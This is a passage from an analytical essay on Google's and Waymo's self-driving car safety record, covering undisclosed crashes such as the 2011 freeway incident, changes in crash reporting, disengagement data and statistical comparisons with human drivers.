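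But Google didn't release the recording that could have settled whether the Lexus was moving first. The transit agency gave its video to the Associated Press in March, and Consumer Watchdog demanded Google's video and technical data. Google said it had no plans to release either, according to the group's account in MotorwayAmerica's *Consumer Watchdog says steering wheels must be required in robot cars*. Eight months earlier, Urmson had published a sensor video of a crash in which the other driver was at fault. Whatever its reasons, Google released that video but withheld the one from a crash that was partly its own fault. This is the best evidence for Simpson's view that the company shouldn't decide what the public sees.

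### The freeway incident of 2011

In 2018 Charles Duhigg reported in The New Yorker on an incident far more serious than anything on Google's list. Salon's *Google engineer triggered self-driving car accident that went unreported* quoted his account at length. In 2011 Anthony Levandowski, the colleague who later accompanied Urmson on the Nevada test, modified the cars' software so he could take them on routes the project had ruled out. Isaac Taylor, a Google executive, objected when he found out. After a shouting match, the two rode in a Prius so Levandowski could show Taylor why the change was necessary.

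As the Prius passed a freeway on-ramp, it boxed in a Toyota Camry that was trying to merge. A human driver could have slowed to let the Camry in, but the software wasn't prepared for the situation, and the cars sped on side by side. The Camry's driver swerved onto the right shoulder, then veered left, and the car spun across the freeway into the median. Levandowski, the safety driver, swerved to avoid it. Taylor injured his spine so badly that he eventually needed several operations.

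The two men did not go back to check on the other driver, and nobody told the police the software had played a part, according to Jalopnik's *The Engineer In The Google Vs. Uber 'Stolen Tech' Case Really Was Terrible*. Levandowski e-mailed colleagues a video with the subject line "Prius vs. Camry" and defended the episode as a source of valuable data.

Google told Duhigg that the Camry's crash was "an unfortunate single-car accident" and that the Camry had "failed to yield to traffic". It wouldn't show him the video or give him the exact date and place. Much of Duhigg's account rests on unnamed sources, but Google conceded that the Camry crashed and disputed only the blame.

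Whether the incident belonged on the 2015 list depends on what counts as an accident. Every entry on the list involves contact with a Google car, and the Prius touched nothing. Someone who defines an accident as requiring such contact could honestly leave the Camry out, just as most drivers wouldn't count a crash they had narrowly avoided. California's reporting rule didn't apply, since it came three years later.

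However, Google had written that it was summarising "all accidents" in which its cars had been "involved", without mentioning contact. If the Prius's software helped to force another car off the road, the Prius was involved in the ordinary sense of the word. Leaving out incidents without contact, and not saying so, also made the list misleading on the most important point. Readers would have concluded that six years of testing had hurt nobody, when one of Google's own executives had needed surgery. Google could have kept its definition and added a sentence about such incidents.

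Duhigg also described a test car nicknamed KITT, which braked suddenly because it couldn't tell a yellow light from a red one. A pickup truck hit it from behind and crushed the rear so badly that Google retired the car. Two employees later sought medical treatment. Google said it had submitted a report and everyone had left the scene "on their own accord". The closest match on the 2015 list is the October 2012 crash. Google described the car in that crash as stopped at a light and didn't mention sudden braking or a wrecked car, so either it left out important details or KITT's crash isn't on the list.

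Urmson's documented part in this is small. He was leading the engineering in 2011, and in May 2015 he wrote the post that reported 11 minor accidents and no injuries. Salon's and Jalopnik's accounts of the incident don't mention him. His position doesn't establish that he knew what had happened on the freeway or decided what the list would include.

### What replaced the monthly reports

The last monthly report covered November 2016. When the project became Waymo that December, the company took down the page of reports and republished them as blog posts without the crash logs. The original report for August 2016 described five collisions and the new version none, according to Business Insider's *Google's newly spun-out self driving car company no longer publishes monthly accident reports* (2017). The explanation of the bus crash remained because Google had put it in the main text. Waymo pointed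 out that its crash reports were still available from the DMV, but this was true only for crashes in California from September 2014 onward.

Federal regulators at first relied on companies to volunteer information. In September 2017 NHTSA invited them to publish safety assessments covering 12 topics, and Waymo was the first to do so. In a Consumer Watchdog press release, Simpson said Waymo's document read "more like a marketing brochure", but credited the company with "at least" doing something.

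NHTSA made crash reporting compulsory in June 2021. Its order covers any crash in which the automated system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact, so companies can no longer classify a crash as manual because the driver took over at the last second. It also covers crashes in which the automated car made no contact but allegedly contributed to another vehicle's collision. Google would probably have had to report the Camry crash under that definition. An amendment in June 2025 gave companies five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those involving a death or an airbag deployment. They report less serious crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, which would exclude many of the minor crashes on Google's old list.

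Waymo also returned to publishing crash data. In October 2020 it released a paper on 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, which described 18 collisions and 29 more that, according to computer simulations, would have happened if safety drivers hadn't taken over. Since September 2024 it has run a website with downloadable data on its driverless cars' crashes. NHTSA also publishes the reports it receives, but companies still write the descriptions and can ask the agency to keep parts of them confidential.

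## Whether the record showed that the cars were safe

To judge from a list of crashes whether cars are safe, one needs to know how far the cars drove and how often human drivers crash. For Google's cars, one also needs to know what would have happened without the safety drivers.

### The goal and the 94 per cent figure

Urmson told the senators that fully self-driving cars could significantly reduce road deaths, then more than 38,000 a year in the United States, "especially since 94% of accidents in the U.S. are due to human error". The 94% figure implied that the cars could prevent most of those deaths.

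The 94 per cent figure comes from a NHTSA survey of about 5,500 crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators chose a "critical reason" for each crash, meaning the last failure in the chain of events that led to it, and the figure is the share of crashes in which that failure was a driver's. NHTSA warned against reading the critical reason as the cause. If somebody takes a badly signed bend too fast, investigators can record a driver error even though a better sign would also have prevented the crash. The figure also doesn't show how many of those crashes a computer would have avoided.

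The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety later estimated that self-driving cars might prevent only about a third of crashes. Its researchers examined more than 5,000 police-reported crashes, according to Fudzilla. An industry consortium objected that they had counted only crashes caused by perception errors or incapacitated drivers as preventable. If the cars also kept to speed limits and traffic laws, the consortium said, they would prevent 72 per cent of the crashes in the same data. That assumption seems fairer to a car that Google had designed to drive defensively. But neither estimate subtracts the new crashes that software would cause.

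Urmson's goal doesn't depend on the 94 per cent figure, though. Alcohol is a factor in 41 per cent of fatal US crashes, according to Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. A computer that merely drove as well as a sober person could prevent many of those crashes.

Urmson gave the senators no crash rate at which Google would consider its cars ready. He didn't give one in an article by the Volpe Center, a federal transport research centre, either, where he said that Google tested the software "to the point where we're confident in it". Google was not unusual in this. Brad Templeton, who had worked on Google's car some years earlier, wrote in *Google releases detailed intervention rates* (2016) that people had proposed standards ranging from matching the average driver to being 100 times safer.

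### The evidence of improvement

Urmson's best evidence that the cars were improving came from a report Google filed with the California DMV in December 2015. The state required companies to count disengagements, or switches from autonomous to manual mode, that happened because the technology failed or because safety required the driver to take over. Google reported 341 of these in 424,331 miles between September 2014 and November 2015.

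In 272 cases, the software detected a fault and told the safety driver to take control, with a red light and a chime. Korosec (2016) reported in *Humans Saved Google's Self-Driving Cars From 13 Accidents* that the cars drove 785 miles per failure at the start of the period and 5,318 at the end. Typical faults, according to the following year's report (Waymo, 2016), were a broken connection between the main and backup systems or an odd reading from a sensor. But the count leaves out any error that the software did not detect. The safety drivers' average response time of 0.84 seconds also covers only the cases in which the car alerted them.

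In the other 69 cases, safety drivers took over on their own judgement. Google's engineers replayed such events in a simulator. They started from the car's recording, left the software in control, and predicted what the car and everyone around it would have done next. They could also vary the speeds and positions to see whether a near miss would have become a crash. In 13 of the 69 cases, the car would have hit something, which Google called a simulated contact. Two of the 13 involved traffic cones, and reckless driving by others caused three.

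Eight of the 13 happened in about 53,000 miles in late 2014 and only five in about 370,000 miles in 2015, so the rate fell from one every 6,600 miles to one every 74,000. The numbers are small, but the difference is very unlikely to be luck. If the true rate had stayed constant, the chance of so many of the 13 falling in the first 53,000 miles would have been less than 1 in 20,000. Better software is the most likely explanation, since the miles per technology failure rose over the same period, though Google could instead have changed what it tested or how it judged the results.

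### The sceptics' case

The same report shows that trained people were preventing crashes. Schoettle and Sivak of the University of Michigan counted eight crashes in autonomous mode from January to September 2015. Adding the year's five simulated contacts gives at least 13 collisions in about 370,000 miles, or 35 per million, if nobody had been at the controls. Some of these would have been trivial, and other drivers caused most of the eight real crashes. Still, every crash rate published for Google's cars at the time was for software and a safety driver working together, while Google wanted to put cars on the road without a safety driver.

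Google also judged which takeovers it had to report. Its cars switched out of autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons such as the end of a shift, and the state didn't want the routine ones reported. But the rule left the company to decide when safety had "required" a takeover, and Google did this by replaying events in its own simulator. The replays relied on assumptions about how a cyclist or another driver would have responded if the test driver hadn't taken over, and a wrong assumption could make a crash look like a near miss, or the reverse.

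Templeton pointed out that the cars drove in California's mild, snowless weather. Urmson partly conceded this, warning that simulated contacts might become more frequent as Google moved to busier roads or worse weather. Templeton estimated that people hit something about once every 100,000 miles, counting unreported bumps, and have a crash reported to the police once every 500,000 miles. In 2015, Google's cars were fairly close to the human rate on the first measure, but on easier roads.

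He also wrote that safety takeovers were becoming more frequent, because 29 of the 69 happened in the last five months. This looks like a mistake, because at roughly 10,000 miles a week, the cars would have driven about half of the period's miles in those months. A constant rate would have produced slightly more than 29 takeovers.

The rate of safety takeovers hardly fell either. In the year to November 2016, it dropped by only 19 per cent, from 0.16 to 0.13 per thousand miles, which could easily be chance, while technology failures per mile dropped by 89 per cent. Waymo's headline 75 per cent reduction in all disengagements therefore came almost entirely from fewer technology failures. Takeovers are a poor measure of progress, though, because Google told its drivers to take control whenever they had doubts. In *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports*, Templeton added that companies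 interpreted the rule differently, so their disengagement rates couldn't be reliably compared.

### Crash rates from a handful of crashes

In March 2016 Urmson testified to 17 minor crashes "while driving autonomously" in 1.4 million autonomous miles, or about 12 per million miles. He may have overstated the number. Researchers at Virginia Tech counted 16 crashes up to the end of October 2015, 11 of them in autonomous mode, and Korosec reported in January that Google's cars had been in 17 accidents. If Urmson mistakenly gave the total for both modes, and the bus crash in February was the only autonomous-mode crash after October, the rate was closer to nine per million.

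In the data that Google published in June 2015, whether the software or Google's own employees had the lower crash rate depends on how one crash is classified. The cars had six crashes in autonomous mode, or 5.9 per million miles, and six in manual mode, or 7.5 per million miles. In the February 2015 crash, the safety driver took over only just before the impact. If that crash is counted as autonomous rather than manual, the rates become 6.9 in autonomous mode and 6.3 in manual mode.

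The counts are so small that a single crash can reverse the result. With six crashes in a million miles, the true rate could plausibly be from about two to 13 per million. The two modes were also used for different kinds of driving, and nobody outside Google knew how much the driving differed.

### RAND's 275 million miles

Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so measuring their rate takes far more driving. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to demonstrate, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher.

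Suppose the cars are exactly as deadly as human drivers. The chance of a death in any one mile is then 0.0000000109, and the chance of getting through n miles without one is (1 − 0.0000000109)^n. A clean record becomes convincing once it would be unlikely for cars this dangerous, so we need the number of miles at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

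A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Google's fleet, at its pace in the summer of 2016, would have needed about 260 years. The 275 million figure is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death would raise it to about 435 million, and estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. Google also kept changing the software, so its early miles did not test the car it had in 2016.

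One of RAND's researchers went further, telling Fortune (2016) that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about "safety and reliability". That is true of deaths but too strong for other crashes. By the same formula, about 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars' rate of reported injuries was no higher than that of human drivers.

The RAND result weakens the argument that Google's lack of deaths proved its cars were safe. It is also a partial defence of Google, which could not have proved their safety by test driving, however careful it was. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies would need other methods as well, and that some uncertainty would remain even then.

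### Three comparisons with human drivers

Three groups of researchers compared Google's record with that of human drivers and reached different conclusions from nearly the same crashes. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, which show roughly how much each figure could vary by chance.

| Comparison | Crashes counted for Google | Google's cars, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
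|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2015 | All, however minor | 9.1 (4.5–16.3) | 4.1 (3.5–4.7) |
| Virginia Tech, 2016 | Serious enough to report to the police | 3.2 (0.4–11.4) | 4.2 (2.8–9.9) |
| IIHS, 2017 | Serious enough to report to the police | 2.2 (0.4–6.4) | 6.1 (5.9–6.2) |

*A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles* (Schoettle and Sivak, 2015) compared the crash rate of self-driving cars, which had 11 crashes in 1.2 million miles, with that of human drivers. The data included test cars from Delphi and Audi, but Google's cars had driven 99 per cent of the miles. Schoettle and Sivak raised the national rate for human drivers from 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles to 4.1 to allow for unreported crashes. Google's cars still crashed at more than twice that rate, though the confidence intervals overlapped and the other driver was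 at fault every time.

The main weakness of this comparison is that Google's figure includes every bump, however slight, while the human figure, even after the adjustment, covers only crashes that did enough damage to warrant a police report.

Google then commissioned the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (2016) to make a fairer comparison. In *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data*, Blanco, Atwood and colleagues graded each crash by its force, damage and injuries. Seven of the 11 were too minor to count, and the other four amounted to 3.2 crashes per million miles, against an estimated 4.2 for human drivers. They also used recordings from the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers to capture the minor bumps that police data miss. With these included, people crashed 20.2 times per million miles and Google's cars 8.7 times.

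Google's funding is a reason to check the method, but grading crashes by severity was the right correction. The researchers also acknowledged that there was "too much uncertainty" to draw a firm conclusion about the more serious crashes. The comparison with the volunteers is too favourable to Google, because its cars had safety drivers who could intervene and the volunteers did not. Without safety drivers, Google's cars would have had about 35 collisions per million miles, as calculated above, compared with the volunteers' 20.2, though chance could account for the difference.

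Eric Teoh and David Kidd of the IIHS, who had no funding from Google, reported the most favourable of the three results. They compared the cars' crash rate with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in Mountain View, where the cars did most of their driving, and found that it was 64 per cent lower. But the cars' rate of 2.2 crashes per million miles was based on only three crashes, and the top of its confidence interval was slightly above the human rate.

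Teoh and Kidd found that Google's cars did clearly worse on one measure. Other drivers hit them from behind 7.1 times per million miles, compared with 2.7 for the volunteers, and here the intervals don't overlap. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, examined this using California's reports up to March 2020, most of them from after Urmson left. The gap narrowed when he compared the cars with people driving in similar business districts. Drivers hit the self-driving cars more often when the cars were stopped than when they were moving, so he suspected the cars' choice of where and when to stop more than sudden braking. John Simpson therefore had reason to suspect that the cars' behaviour contributed to these crashes, though he was probably wrong about how.

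### Waymo's driverless record

The evidence is much better now, because Waymo's cars have driven long distances with nobody at the wheel. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the crash descriptions that companies must send to NHTSA and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with an uncertainty interval of 60 to 75 per cent, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

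Crashes with injuries were 81 per cent less frequent for Waymo's cars, partly because nearly half of those that crashed had no one inside to be hurt. Two of the 64 crashes caused serious injuries and none was fatal. The advantage was smaller in San Francisco, at 35 per cent, and there were too few crashes with cyclists to tell whether Waymo did better or worse. A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers in 2025 similarly found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 56.7 million miles. The two studies cover mostly the same driving, so they support each other less than they seem to.

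The IIHS once expected self-driving cars to prevent about a third of crashes, but its own data now favour the industry's figure of 72 per cent. Its president, David Harkey, said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". He added that federal data collection wasn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. For example, NHTSA doesn't require companies to report their mileage, and the researchers could calculate Waymo's crash rate only because the company publishes its mileage voluntarily.

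The study excluded freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them in those years. A low average can also hide particular faults. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and the National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Deaths remain too rare to measure. Even the 200 million driverless miles that Waymo had reached by June 2026 fall short of RAND's minimum, and they include a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, killing one person.

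Waymo's record is strong evidence that Urmson was right about what the technology could become, but weak evidence about the safety of the 2016 cars, which had different sensors and software and a person ready to take over. Teoh and colleagues see the consistency between their 68 per cent and the 2017 figure of 64 per cent as a sign that the company has maintained its level of safety. But the earlier figure came from three crashes in cars with safety drivers. A fourth would have changed it to about 52 per cent, and nobody knows how many crashes the safety drivers had prevented.
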